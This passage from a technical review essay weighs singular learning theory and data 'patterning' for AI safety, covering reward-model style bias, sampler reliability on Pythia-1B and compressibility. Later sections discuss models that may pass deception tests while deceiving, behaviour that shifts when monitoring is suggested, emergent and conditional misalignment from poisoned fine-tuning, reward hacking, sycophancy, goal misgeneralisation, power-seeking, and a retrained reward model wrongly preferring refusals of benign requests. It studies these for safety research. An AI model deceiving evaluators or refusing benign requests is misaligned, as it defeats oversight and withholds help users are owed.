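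This shows that the length rule was too strong, but not that length alone is not enough. The rule changed a pair's weight by about 2.5 for each standard deviation of length difference, so weights within the permitted range ran from about 3.4 down to −1.5. If its weights had varied only as much as patterning's, the rule would have been less than a quarter as steep. Wang and colleagues describe this baseline as matched to the scale of patterning's weights, but acknowledge that they didn't tune it and that a different strength might work better.

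In that run, patterning raised the score on Hard by 12.2 points and lowered it by 13.6 on Easy and 1.5 on RewardBench 2. If every effect of the length rule shrank in proportion, weakening the rule to give the same gain on Hard would lower the score by about 17 points on Easy and 4 on RewardBench 2. Patterning would still do better, but the effects may not be proportional, and only further runs at lower strengths could show whether they are.

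An even simpler correction changes neither the training data nor the model. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a penalty that subtracts 0.001 from an answer's score for each character. For a reward model of similar size to Gemma 2 9B, RM-Bench accuracy rose by 9.7 points on Hard and 1.7 overall, and fell by 6.0 on Easy. The 15-observable target gave almost the same changes, with a rise of 10.2 on Hard and 1.7 overall, and a fall of 5.6 on Easy. The comparison isn't exact because the reward models differ and the penalised one started with a higher score on Hard. But the penalty takes almost no computation, so it would be an obvious check to run on the Gemma reward model.

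Wang and colleagues compare their results mainly with those of *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a sparse autoencoder to break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Sun and colleagues generated 500 pairs of identically worded answers, one with Markdown formatting and one without, and found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. They then set those features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. The method needs no retraining, but it does need a suitable existing autoencoder.

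SteerRM raised accuracy on Hard by 3.4 to 10.3 points across six reward models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B language model. With features identified from RM-Bench's own answers, it gained 13.2 points on Hard for one of the models and 2.0 overall. Wang and colleagues treat 13.2 points as the largest gain reported for SteerRM on Hard, and describe their own gain of 14.2 as comparable.

But Sun and colleagues report larger gains from another experiment, in which they took features identified in one reward model and suppressed them in five others. One of these models gained 14.2 points on Hard and 0.6 overall. Another gained 28.4 on Hard but lost 6.5 overall. Patterning's gain on Hard is therefore within the range that SteerRM achieved without retraining. The two methods can't be ranked from these figures because they were applied to different reward models with different starting scores.

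Where developers can afford it, collecting better data works far better than any of these corrections. Wang and colleagues reproduce scores for a Llama 3.1 8B reward model that other researchers trained on 26 million carefully selected preference pairs. It reached 86.5% on Hard, compared with 56.6% for the patterned Gemma model. Patterning is meant to get more out of an existing dataset, and developers could also use it on a better one.

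### Reusing the weights on other models

The weights computed for Gemma 2 9B also worked on other Gemma 2 models. Wang and colleagues reused them, without measuring new susceptibilities, to train reward models built on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the three-observable target.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
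|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |

The gain on Llama was less than twice its standard error of 1.6, so it may be due to chance. The 15-observable weights showed the same pattern, raising accuracy on Hard by 8.3 points for the 2B model, 6.7 for the 27B model and 1.9 for Llama. On the 27B model they also raised overall accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.0. The weights evidently capture something about the data that affects more than one model, though the Llama results suggest that the effect depends on the model family or how the models were trained.

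Transfer matters because the measurements take a lot of computation. Estimating the susceptibilities for Gemma 2 9B took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, and each target then required a full retraining. The sampler ran four chains, and if each supplied the listed 100 draws, the model had to score every training pair at 400 parameter settings. Ordinary training runs one forward and one backward pass on each pair. The measurement therefore took roughly 100 times as much computation as one training run, by the counting method Wang and Murfet used for the small language model.

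Trial and error is therefore a strong alternative here too, unless one set of measurements works for several models, especially larger ones. The weights from the 9B model did give similar gains on a model three times its size.

### How much the benchmark results establish

The same 1,327 RM-Bench prompts were used to define the target and to score the result. The reward model never trained on RM-Bench's answers, which limits the scope for overfitting to the benchmark. But the weights depend on how each training pair's loss varies with the losses on those prompts, so they might favour pairs that help with RM-Bench and little else. A simple check would be to compute the weights and choose the settings on half of the prompts, then score the model on the other half. A test on style-controlled answers from a different source would be more demanding.

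Wang and colleagues chose the main target and its strength after trying a range of settings, so luck might have inflated the result. The published runs show little sign of this. The main target raised the score on Hard by 12.2 points in a single run and by an average of 14.2 over five seeds. Another target from the same search, (4, −1, −2) with a multiplier of 100, raised it by 10.8 in a single run and 9.2 on average. However, repeating a setting with new seeds only guards against a lucky run, so the chosen settings might still be fitted too closely to RM-Bench.

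A developer who wants to avoid side effects may prefer that alternative target. It lowered the average RewardBench 2 score by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and the Easy score by 6.8 points instead of 14.0. In a single run, it still lowered the score on Easy benign requests by 24.9 points.

As in the parentheses experiment, the theory supplied the direction of the intervention but not its strength. The predicted change is proportional to the multiplier times β, and with nβ = 300 and 74,508 pairs, β is about 0.004. A multiplier of 250 therefore gives an effective strength of about 1. Taken literally, the equation predicts that the Easy loss will rise by 2 and the Hard loss will fall by 2. These changes are comparable to the losses themselves and too large for the linear approximation to be reliable. Wang and colleagues present the direction's usefulness at this strength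 as an empirical finding.

RewardBench 2 is the main evidence from outside RM-Bench, and both main targets lowered the score on it. It isn't a held-out test, because the researchers also consulted it when choosing targets and strengths. If anything, consulting it should have made the drops look smaller than they would on a held-out benchmark.

Wang and colleagues did not train a language model on the debiased reward model's scores, which is the largest gap in their work. It is therefore unknown whether the intervention would lead to shorter, more accurate or more helpful answers, or whether a language model no longer rewarded for length would exploit some other weakness in the scores. As a next step, Wang and colleagues suggest defining observables by the behaviour of a language model trained on these scores.

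RM-Bench scores are only a rough guide to how well language models trained on a reward model will perform. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between the two, but they tested only four reward models and the result was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07). Shinoda and colleagues used several reward models to label training data for language models and found that the reward models' average benchmark accuracy did not predict which language models did best. In one case, the simple length penalty raised a language model's length-corrected win rate against a reference model from 37.5% to 44.5% but lowered its uncorrected win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%.

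Other researchers working on reward-model bias have tested the language models trained with their reward models. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reduced the influence of length, formatting and sycophancy during reward-model training and reported that the resulting language models performed better on several benchmarks. *RRM* describes a reward model built on the same version of Gemma 2 9B, with augmented data to reduce style bias, and two language models trained using it. A comparable test of patterning would involve training one copy of a language model with the original reward model and another with the patterned one, then comparing their answers for length, accuracy and refusals of benign requests.

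## Whether the measurements are reliable and add to cheaper ones

The reward-model intervention relied on samples drawn around a trained network with 9 billion parameters, and LLC estimates for large language models rely on the same kind of sampling. At this scale, no exact values are known against which to check the samples, so a developer who wants to act on them needs other evidence that they describe the trained network. The developer also needs a reason to prefer sampling to curvature, ablation or ordinary gradients, which usually take much less computation.

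### How far the sampler moves the weights

The most detailed check so far is Ji and colleagues' study of Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters and 154 public training checkpoints. They divided the model into 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs (the layers that process each token separately). The task was to predict the next closing bracket in nested strings such as ( [ ] ). The finished model ranked the correct closing bracket first about 60% of the time.

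Before measuring any geometry, the researchers identified a circuit of 26 components that do the task by disabling components one at a time, restoring them in groups and tracing what each one passed on. In one test, they deleted information about unclosed brackets from the components that write it. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting random information of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. Earlier LLC studies at this scale had no independently identified circuit to compare with their estimates.

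The researchers then ran the usual sampler, SGLD, on five components and on the whole model at four checkpoints. They counted a sample as local if the model's predictions and accuracy hardly changed and no block of weights moved by more than half its typical size. With the standard settings, none of the 48 chains ended within these limits. The weights had typically moved by three times their own size with the smaller step size and seven times with the larger.

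Noise accounts for most of this movement. Each update adds noise with a variance equal to the step size, so after 160 updates with a step size of 0.00001, each weight has drifted by about √0.0016, or 0.04. The slope of the loss has little effect on the distance travelled, but it affects the result by fine-tuning the model on the sampled data over many steps. In at least 21 of the 24 cases, the average loss ended up below the trained model's loss and the LLC estimate was negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient.

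When Ji and colleagues surveyed all the components, they used a weaker pull toward the trained weights, and the whole model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the sampled networks retained almost nothing the model had learned.

For this model, the researchers found no setting of the pull that kept the samples local and still let the loss shape them. Keeping each weight within about a twentieth of its typical size requires a localization strength γ of about 700,000, compared with the standard 100. By the formula for how γ and nβ interact, a direction would then need a curvature of about 1,100 to contribute half as much as a fully constrained one. At that strength, the samples just reproduce the bell curve that the pull imposes.

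A smooth, repeatable LLC curve is therefore not enough evidence that the sampler stayed near the solution. A developer should also check how far the weights moved and how much the predictions changed. Ji and colleagues' finding doesn't invalidate every LLC estimate for a large model, because they ran plain SGLD, while some other studies use a form that adapts the step size to each weight.

### Inside the local region, the estimate is mostly curvature

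Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing small perturbations directly and checking that the predictions still held. They also computed the Fisher information of every component at every checkpoint. This gives the curvature of the loss when loss is measured as the difference between the predictions and the trained model's. When the perturbations were 2.5% of the typical weight size, the average rise in loss matched the curvature prediction to within 0.04%.

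The LLC estimate therefore provided almost no information beyond curvature. At the final checkpoint, it ranked the 144 components in nearly the same order as the Fisher trace, the sum of the curvatures in all directions, with a rank correlation of 0.997. At the sampler's settings, a direction with curvature μ contributes ½ · nβμ / (γ + nβμ) to the estimate. When γ is much larger than nβμ, this is close to ½ · nβμ / γ, so the estimate is roughly the sum of the curvatures multiplied by a constant.

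Raising nβ relative to γ brings the estimate closer to what the theory describes, a count of constrained directions. The count would level off at the learning coefficient if the directions divided cleanly into constrained and free, but it kept rising because the curvatures vary continuously, without a gap. Over the upper part of the range of ratios in the main analysis, each tenfold increase in the ratio of nβ to γ multiplied the count by about four. The LLC reported for a component therefore depended on the choice of settings.

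The comparison with the circuit gave mixed results. At the final checkpoint, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the change in predictions when each component was disabled. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16. Scaling the perturbations differently raised the two figures to 0.86 and 0.56. Unlike the true coefficient, an estimate depends on the choice of coordinates, because the researcher has to decide what counts as a small change in each weight.

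Monitoring depends more on whether the two measurements change at the same time. Ji and colleagues compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step. The median correlation between changes in a component's Fisher trace and changes in the effect of disabling it was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. However, when they replaced each component's effect with the median effect across the model, the correlation was still 0.50. Most of the agreement therefore reflects a model-wide trend. A developer could use the trace to see that the model was changing, but would learn much less about which component was responsible.

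A simpler measurement did much better. The researchers scaled each component's output up and down slightly and measured how sharply the predictions responded. Changes in this response correlated at 0.97 with changes in the effect of disabling the component, and once the researchers accounted for it, the Fisher trace had almost no association left. This is expected, since scaling an output down slightly is a mild form of disabling it, but the measurement requires only a few runs of the network per component, with no sampling or second derivatives. The geometric measurements used the same bracket strings as inputs, so they also required choosing a task.

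Over training, the far-ranging SGLD estimates did track something that the local measurements missed, the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. The correlation was 0.46 after similar adjustments, but between neighbouring checkpoints it was 0.02. Such an estimate may reflect slow development, but a developer could not use it to decide when to step in.

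All this evidence comes from one model and one artificial task. For now, it makes sense to compute the Fisher trace and run the ablations first, and to spend compute on LLC sampling only if it predicts something they don't.

### Compressibility as an outside check

Evidence from model compression is more favorable to the LLC. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compares LLC estimates with how coarsely one can round a network's weights before its performance suffers. Developers routinely round weights to save memory. For example, a weight limited to 16 possible values takes 4 bits instead of the usual 16 or 32.

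The volume law suggests why the two should be related. Rounding to a grid with spacing h places each weight somewhere in an interval of length h, so the rounded network lies somewhere in a small cell of volume h^d, where d is the number of weights. For the loss to rise by no more than ε, the cell should fit inside the region of near-optimal settings, whose volume shrinks like ε^λ. Setting the two volumes equal and taking logarithms gives

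bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that a network with a higher learning coefficient λ has a smaller region of low loss around its solution, so it needs a finer grid. They also prove a related theorem about using a model to send compressed data. For a dataset of n examples, the message is longer than the ideal code by λ log n to leading order. The classical result for regular models is (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters.

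They tested the relationship on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the rise in loss below 0.5 and plotted it against the LLC estimate. Over a large part of training, the points lay close to a straight line, with R² values of 0.98 or more. This is evidence from outside the theory that the estimates track a practical property of models of this size.

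The fit is less impressive than the R² suggests, partly because Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of each line. Also, in most of the models, the LLC estimate and the number of levels required both rise smoothly throughout training. They also plotted the number of levels against the training step and got curves of similar shape, so any quantity that grows steadily during training might have fitted well. A stronger test would be to compare models of the same size at the same training step, trained on different data or with different settings, and see whether the LLC predicts which of them compresses better.

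Other forms of compression gave weaker results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly followed the LLC, but for the largest model the relationship flattened late in training. Removing attention heads at random gave curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

Urdshals and colleagues also call the size of their estimates unrealistic, since the values are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights. With a coefficient of 300, a billion weights and ε = 0.5, the formula predicts 0.0000003 bits per weight, but real networks need several. The formula drops a constant factor in the volume law, which must account for nearly all the bits in a network this large. So the estimates may rank checkpoints correctly even if they are far from the true coefficient.

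One LLC estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 processor. Rounding a model's weights and measuring the loss is a much quicker way to find out how far it will compress, so the compression study is valuable mainly as a test of the LLC.

### When the singularities are only approximate

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob questions whether the theory behind the estimates applies to real networks. Vaintrob accepts Watanabe's theorems, but they describe a fixed network as the amount of data grows without limit, while real networks have enormous numbers of parameters and limited data. In the worst case, the amount of data needed for the formulas to be accurate grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

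The theorems also require the loss to be exactly flat along the free directions. Suppose the two-parameter strip had a slight slope along its length, so that the excess loss was (u + v)² + 0.000001 · (u − v)². The model now has a single best setting, and it is regular with a coefficient of 1. But with 10,000 examples, moving along the strip within a ball of radius 1 changes the total loss by at most 0.02, so the posterior spreads along the strip as if it were flat, and the model behaves as if its coefficient were 1/2. With 100 million examples, the same movement can raise the total loss by as much as 200, and the coefficient of 1 applies. Slight slopes like this are everywhere in real networks, so the infinite-data coefficient may have little to do with how they behave on the amount of data they get.

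In the strip example, the coefficient is 1/2 up to a certain amount of data and 1 beyond it. Vaintrob's more serious examples have no such dividing line. In one, a model learns to write a matrix as a product of two others. SLT gives a precise answer if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent parts, are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In trained networks, the singular values decline gradually, roughly as i^(−0.4) for the i-th largest, so the thousandth is still about 6% of the first. Vaintrob reports that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, whatever the cut-off.

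The other example is modular addition, a task researchers have used to study grokking. Mean-field theory, an approach from physics, predicts the free energy there by treating each neuron's weights as a random draw from a shared distribution. To first order, the free energy depends on the combined freedom of many neurons' weights to vary, not on a region around any singularity.

The Pythia-1B measurements suggest that this applies to real language models too. The count of constrained directions never levels off, as one would expect from a gradual range of curvatures. Such a range also affects predictions of when one solution will replace another. For instance, the estimate that the posterior would switch solutions at about 117,000 examples depended on each solution's coefficient staying the same as data accumulated.

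Proponents partially answer this by treating the temperature as a choice of resolution. Urdshals and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and Murfet that temperature works this way, so each estimate describes the loss at one level of detail. In the sloping strip, an estimate of 1/2 would be correct at coarse resolution and 1 at fine resolution. Urdshals and colleagues accept that this effect isn't fully understood. As a precaution, they compare checkpoints of a single model using the same settings, on the hypothesis that any distortion is then similar across checkpoints.

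That is reasonable for following one training run, but the choice of resolution can still change the conclusion. In Pythia-1B, changes in the Fisher trace, which corresponds to a low nβ, had a median correlation of 0.56 with changes in the effects of circuit components. Once the trace was taken into account, the count at high nβ added almost nothing for those components (a correlation of 0.09), although it added a good deal for the others. Ji and colleagues explain that the circuit components grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, which raises the trace, the sum of the curvatures, without raising the count. A developer who monitored only the count would have missed much of the circuit's growth.

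Vaintrob doesn't regard any of this as a reason to stop measuring. In the same post, Vaintrob praises several of the field's experiments, including the early work on susceptibilities, as good results about the statistical physics of learning that don't depend on singularities. If that is right, experiments have to show that the measurements are reliable, because the theorems don't guarantee it.

### From the posterior to gradient descent

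A perfect description of the posterior would still describe Bayesian learning, but developers train with gradient descent. The best-known evidence that the two are close is *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021), by Chris Mingard, Joar Skalse and colleagues. They trained networks many times on small classification tasks and recorded how often each resulting function appeared. These frequencies closely matched the functions' estimated posterior probabilities. This work helps explain why Skalse, a critic of SLT, doesn't object that gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling.

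The result supports the general picture in SLT but not its details, because it compares the probabilities of functions, while the LLC describes the region of parameters around one trained network. Two networks that compute the same function can have different LLCs.

Later work has looked for the theory's predictions in ordinary training. Urdshals and colleagues describe experiments on a toy model in which the loss fell as the LLC rose, both when Bayesian learning received more data and when SGD took more steps. They think theory explains the Bayesian case well, but they consider the SGD result an empirical finding. They also say their framework does not yet explain the capabilities models gain from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This gap matters for interventions because developers do much of their safety training in those stages.

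The evidence linking the LLC to generalisation had a similar gap. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, wrote that researchers had linked the two only empirically, and that the theoretical guarantees for the older, global coefficient covered only Bayesian methods. They then proved two results that don't depend on how the network was trained.

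First, the rank of the Hessian, which is the number of directions in which the loss curves upwards at a minimum, is at most 2λ. For the strip, the rank and 2λ are both 1. For u⁴ + v⁴, the rank is 0 because the loss is flat to second order, while 2λ is still 1. A low coefficient therefore guarantees a low rank, but the rank can also be low when the coefficient is high.

The second result bounds the number of meaningfully different functions near the best setting. The fewer there are, the less a network can fit accidents of its training data, so its error on new data should be closer to its training error. The bound depends on λ and not directly on the number of parameters, so it could be useful for very large networks.

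These theorems strengthen the link between the LLC and generalisation, but they apply to the true coefficient, not to an SGLD estimate of it, and they assume a smoother loss than ReLU networks have. A proven upper bound could be used in place of the coefficient's exact value, since replacing λ with a larger number only loosens the guarantees. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives such bounds, which match the known exact values for networks with a single input, but nothing comparable exists for language models. The theorems also cover only generalisation to new data from the same distribution, whereas safety problems often involve inputs unlike the training data.

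### What the theory adds to patterning

None of these doubts about the LLC applies directly to the reward-model intervention, because Wang and colleagues never used the coefficient there, only covariances between losses. (The parentheses experiment did make the LLC its target.)

The covariance formula is older than its use in SLT. Wang and colleagues identify it with a 1996 result by Paul Gustafson on how a Bayesian average changes when one observation is given slightly more weight. For neural networks, it is the same quantity as the Bayesian influence function that Kreer and colleagues, among them Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, proposed in 2025. Deriving the formula requires neither learning coefficients nor a singular model.

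SLT gives reasons to trust the formula in neural networks. In a separate paper, Elliott and Murfet used the theory to prove that the covariance estimated from a finite dataset converges to the correct value as the data grow, even in singular models, provided that nβ grows without limit while β shrinks to zero. The theory also supports sampling near one solution. The full posterior of a neural network may spread over many separate regions, and an average over all of them would provide little information about the network the developer trained.

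The proof doesn't cover everything the intervention relies on. It assumes samples from the true local posterior, but SGLD with a fixed step size stays biased however long it runs. It also covers only the susceptibilities, not the weights calculated from them, because a small error in the susceptibilities can cause a large error in their pseudo-inverse. Ridge regularisation would restore the guarantee, but Wang and colleagues used the plain pseudo-inverse and didn't check whether this made a difference.

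A developer needs to know whether a simpler calculation would give equally good weights. Other researchers have used ordinary influence functions to find biased labels in preference data and to remove harmful pairs. Wang and colleagues compared patterning against SteerRM and a length-based rule, so their results don't show how influence functions would have done on the same task.

There is reason to think that an even simpler method might come close. Near the trained network, suppose that an observable has slope a along some direction in parameter space, that an example's loss has slope b, and that the training loss has curvature μ. If the training loss is quadratic and the other two are roughly linear over the distance the sampler moves, the direction contributes

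a · b / (γ + nβμ)

to their covariance. A classical influence function divides by μ instead, so it gives far more weight to flat directions. The reward-model sampler used γ = 50,000 and nβ = 300. A direction with a curvature of 1 therefore has a divisor of 50,300, and one with a curvature of 10 has a divisor of 53,000. The classical method would treat them ten times differently, but here the difference is about 5%. Unless many important directions have curvatures above about 170, the susceptibility is close to the sum of a · b over all directions, divided by γ. That sum is just the dot product of two gradients.

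Computing the gradient weights would take one forward and one backward pass for each training pair. That is about as much computation as one training run, while the sampling takes as much as roughly 100 runs. The samples might still capture effects of the loss's curvature that gradients miss, since small second-order effects can add up over 9 billion parameters. To find out, someone could calculate weights from gradients, from classical influence functions and from susceptibilities, scale them to the same spread, and retrain the reward model with each set. If the gradient weights removed as much style bias as the susceptibility weights and did no more damage elsewhere, a developer would have no reason to use the sampling.

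## Choosing a safety property to aim at

Someone has to decide what the weights should achieve before computing them, whether by sampling or from ordinary gradients. RM-Bench made this easy for style bias because it varies the style of an answer while keeping the content the same. Wang and colleagues point out that their method applies to any bias a benchmark can measure, but deception and power-seeking may have no benchmark that developers can trust. A model that is good at deceiving its developers could also do well on their tests for deception, so a good score would be ambiguous. The difficulty of stating a goal in a form that training can use is called the specification problem, and it may make patterning least effective for the safety properties its proponents most want to target.

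Wang and colleagues expect some failures to be measurable but hard to isolate, including sycophancy and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so a target that penalised all agreement would make the model less accurate. They suggest contrasting more and less sycophantic datasets, but someone would have to sort the datasets first. Even the simple style target had a serious side effect. When a harmless request sounded harmful and the helpful reply was more elaborate than the refusal, the retrained reward model wrongly chose the refusal much more often than before. The researchers could see this because RM-Bench happens to include such requests.

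### Constraints on internal structure

Wang and Murfet propose specifying what happens inside the network instead of how it behaves. One of their examples, meant to capture honesty, is that "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data". To make this precise using susceptibilities, a researcher would collect passages that involve deception, average each attention head's susceptibility over them, and require every average to be close to zero.

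Finding data that satisfies the constraint would be harder than in the experiments so far. The patterning equation predicts how an observable's average will change, but here the target is itself a susceptibility, which is a covariance. Its rate of change depends on how the head's observable, the loss on the deceptive passages and the loss on the reweighted training example all vary together. Three-way averages like this usually take many more samples to estimate.

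It's also unclear how anyone would know that the model had become honest. Novels, court reports and phishing emails all involve deception, but a model's response to reading them is different from its own tendency to deceive. An honest assistant has to understand lies to warn a user about a scam, so removing every response to deceptive text could do harm. When Wang and Murfet suppressed the induction circuit, they could check the result with a separate test of whether the heads matched repeated sequences, but developers have no reliable separate test for deception.

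Another of their examples, meant to capture robustness, is that a model's computations should not differ much between two given distributions. A developer could apply this to prompts that suggest the model is being monitored and prompts that don't. The developer then wouldn't have to define deception, but would still have to choose the right pair of distributions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows how easily a developer could choose the wrong pair. It describes experiments in which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were fine-tuned on recipes, some of them for poisonous fish dishes. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, a model appeared well behaved on standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt mentioned fish or the sea. Comparing prompts that do and don't suggest monitoring could miss this completely.

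Wang and Murfet call the specification problem nontrivial, though perhaps more tractable than specifying good behaviour through training data alone. They describe these uses of patterning as prospective and say the link between their observables and safety properties needs further study.

### Signatures of known failures

Wang and Murfet also suggest learning the target from models already known to misbehave, which requires examples of deception but not a definition of it. Researchers would measure the susceptibilities of many such models, look for patterns that distinguish them from healthy ones, and turn those patterns into constraints.

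Researchers can test a signature on failures they didn't use to build it. A signature derived from models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code should also identify a model trained on bad financial advice, without flagging models that are merely less capable. However, one signature may not be enough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on a common set of eight questions and finds that they misbehave in different ways.

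The signatures would cover only known kinds of failure, since someone has to recognise a failure before adding it to the collection. They could still be useful if they revealed one of these failures in a model whose behaviour looked normal. The recipe models would make a good test. If their susceptibilities on ordinary text differed from those of healthy models, a developer could detect the problem without thinking to ask about fish.

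### When a simpler policy beats a better one

Power-seeking is mainly a worry about models that act, and developers often train these by reinforcement learning. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend SLT to this setting. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its regret, G, is how much less reward it earns on average than the best possible policy. They replace the loss in the posterior with an estimate of the regret from n episodes, and prove that the free energy of a region has the same form as before:

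Fₙ ≈ nG + λ log n

As with loss, the posterior can therefore favour a simpler policy despite its higher regret. If the regrets differ by δG and the learning coefficients by δλ, it does so until n reaches the value that satisfies

n / log n = δλ / δG

The theorem assumes that no episode can earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. This holds in environments without chance events but fails in games of luck. For a policy that is only locally optimal, the formula needs a further condition that has to be checked case by case.

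Elliott and colleagues tested the idea in an 11-by-11 grid where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. The reward is 1 if the mouse arrives in one step and shrinks by a fixed factor for each extra step. The cheese is in the top-left corner in some episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The policy is a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained with a standard policy-gradient method.

With 60% random episodes and a reward factor of 0.98, training typically went through three phases. The mouse first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they produced both transitions most often. Regret fell sharply at each transition while the estimated LLC rose, averaging 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329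 in the third across 25 runs. During the last phase, the LLC drifted down although the policy hardly changed, so it doesn't track behaviour alone.

A developer who stopped one of these runs in the second phase would have a mouse that seeks the corner instead of the cheese. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Elliott and colleagues suggest that something similar could produce power-seeking. Acquiring resources helps with many different tasks, so a policy that always does so may be simpler than one that adapts to each task, and training might favour it despite its higher regret. They didn't test this, and the mouse experiment provides no direct evidence about it.

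### Which environments to add

The corner-seeking policy does as well as possible when the cheese is in the corner. In a random episode, it finds the cheese only if the cheese is neither below the mouse nor to its right, which is true of 4,235 of the 14,520 possible placements, or 29%. In the other 71% it gets no reward, while the best policy gets about 0.88. Its regret is therefore about 0.62 per random episode, or 0.37 overall when 60% of episodes are random.

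The coefficients of the two policies differ by about 203, so δλ/δG is about 540, and the posterior should switch to the cheese-seeking policy after about 4,600 episodes. If only 1% of episodes were random and the coefficients stayed the same, the switch would come after about 420,000 episodes. With no random episodes, both policies have zero regret, and the posterior favours the simpler one however long training lasts. These figures illustrate why a rare kind of episode can matter so much, but they describe an idealised Bayesian learner and rely on the absolute values of LLC estimates, so they don't predict the length of a real training run.

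A developer who wanted the mouse to seek cheese should add episodes in which the cheese is below the mouse or to its right. Both policies do equally well in 29% of episodes with random placement, so those episodes don't help. If they were all replaced with useful ones, the switch would come after about 3,100 random episodes instead of 4,600, again assuming unchanged coefficients. The experiments give some support for adding variety. With a reward factor of 0.99 and 60% or 70% random episodes, training went directly from the first phase to the last, skipping the corner-seeking phase.

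But a developer who already suspects that the mouse is heading for the corner can think of moving the cheese without SLT. The harder case is a developer who doesn't know what the wrong goal might be. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the source of the grid, studies one way to handle that case. Training to minimise average regret gives rare episodes little influence, while minimax training tries to minimise worst-case regret. If the cheese is one step to the right, a corner-seeking mouse earns 0 instead of 1, and minimax training counts that shortfall in full however rare the placement is. The developer doesn't have to identify the corner as the wrong goal, but does need a source of varied episodes and a reward that is correct in all of them.

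Elliott and colleagues propose using patterning to adapt the starting positions automatically, but haven't tried it. Patterning could add something if it found episodes that both policies handle perfectly but that make the unwanted policy more complex, as it did with strings of parentheses. As in the parentheses experiment, though, it would need an example of each policy to measure.

### How much harmful data is too much

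In a list of projects for MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, Murfet and Hoogland propose a question more directly linked to safety. Fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The question is whether one can predict the fraction of harmful code at which this happens. A good answer would help a developer decide how thoroughly to filter a dataset. No study using SLT to answer it seems to have appeared in 2026.

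The free energy formula suggests what a prediction might look like. Suppose that a fraction p of n fine-tuning examples is harmful. A model that stays well behaved predicts each harmful example worse by an amount c, which raises its average loss by pc. A model that learns the harmful behaviour avoids this loss, but its learning coefficient is higher by δλ. The posterior switches to it when

p = δλ · log n / (n · c)

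With 6,000 examples, a coefficient gap of 50 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 14.5%. With 12,000 examples it falls to 7.8%. The number of harmful examples at the threshold rises only from about 870 to 940, so this simple model predicts that the count matters much more than the fraction. Fine-tuning on datasets of different sizes could test this.

However, it predicts only when the model will learn the harmful examples, not whether the model will misbehave elsewhere. A model could fit the same data by writing insecure code and behaving well otherwise. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that such a narrow solution exists, but they needed an extra term in the loss to make a model learn it. The general solution, in which the model also misbehaves elsewhere, reached a lower loss and withstood perturbations better. A low LLC roughly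 means resistance to perturbation, so this result fits the idea of internal model selection, but the comparison didn't use the LLC.

Researchers are already studying the threshold by fine-tuning models directly. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) examines mixtures of correct and incorrect data in coding, finance, health and law, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that broad misalignment depends on the fraction of incorrect data. To be useful, a prediction from SLT would have to save developers from running such tests or be accurate on datasets where the tests mislead.

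The answer also depends on how one measures misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, results vary with the judge and the scoring threshold, and misalignment can be hard to distinguish from a general loss of ability. Results also vary with the questions. In the fish recipe case, a mixture can score below the threshold on standard questions and above it on questions about the sea. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on 200 benign examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but for the same reason, it would be worth repeating the test on prompts that resemble the code.

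### Knobs and settings

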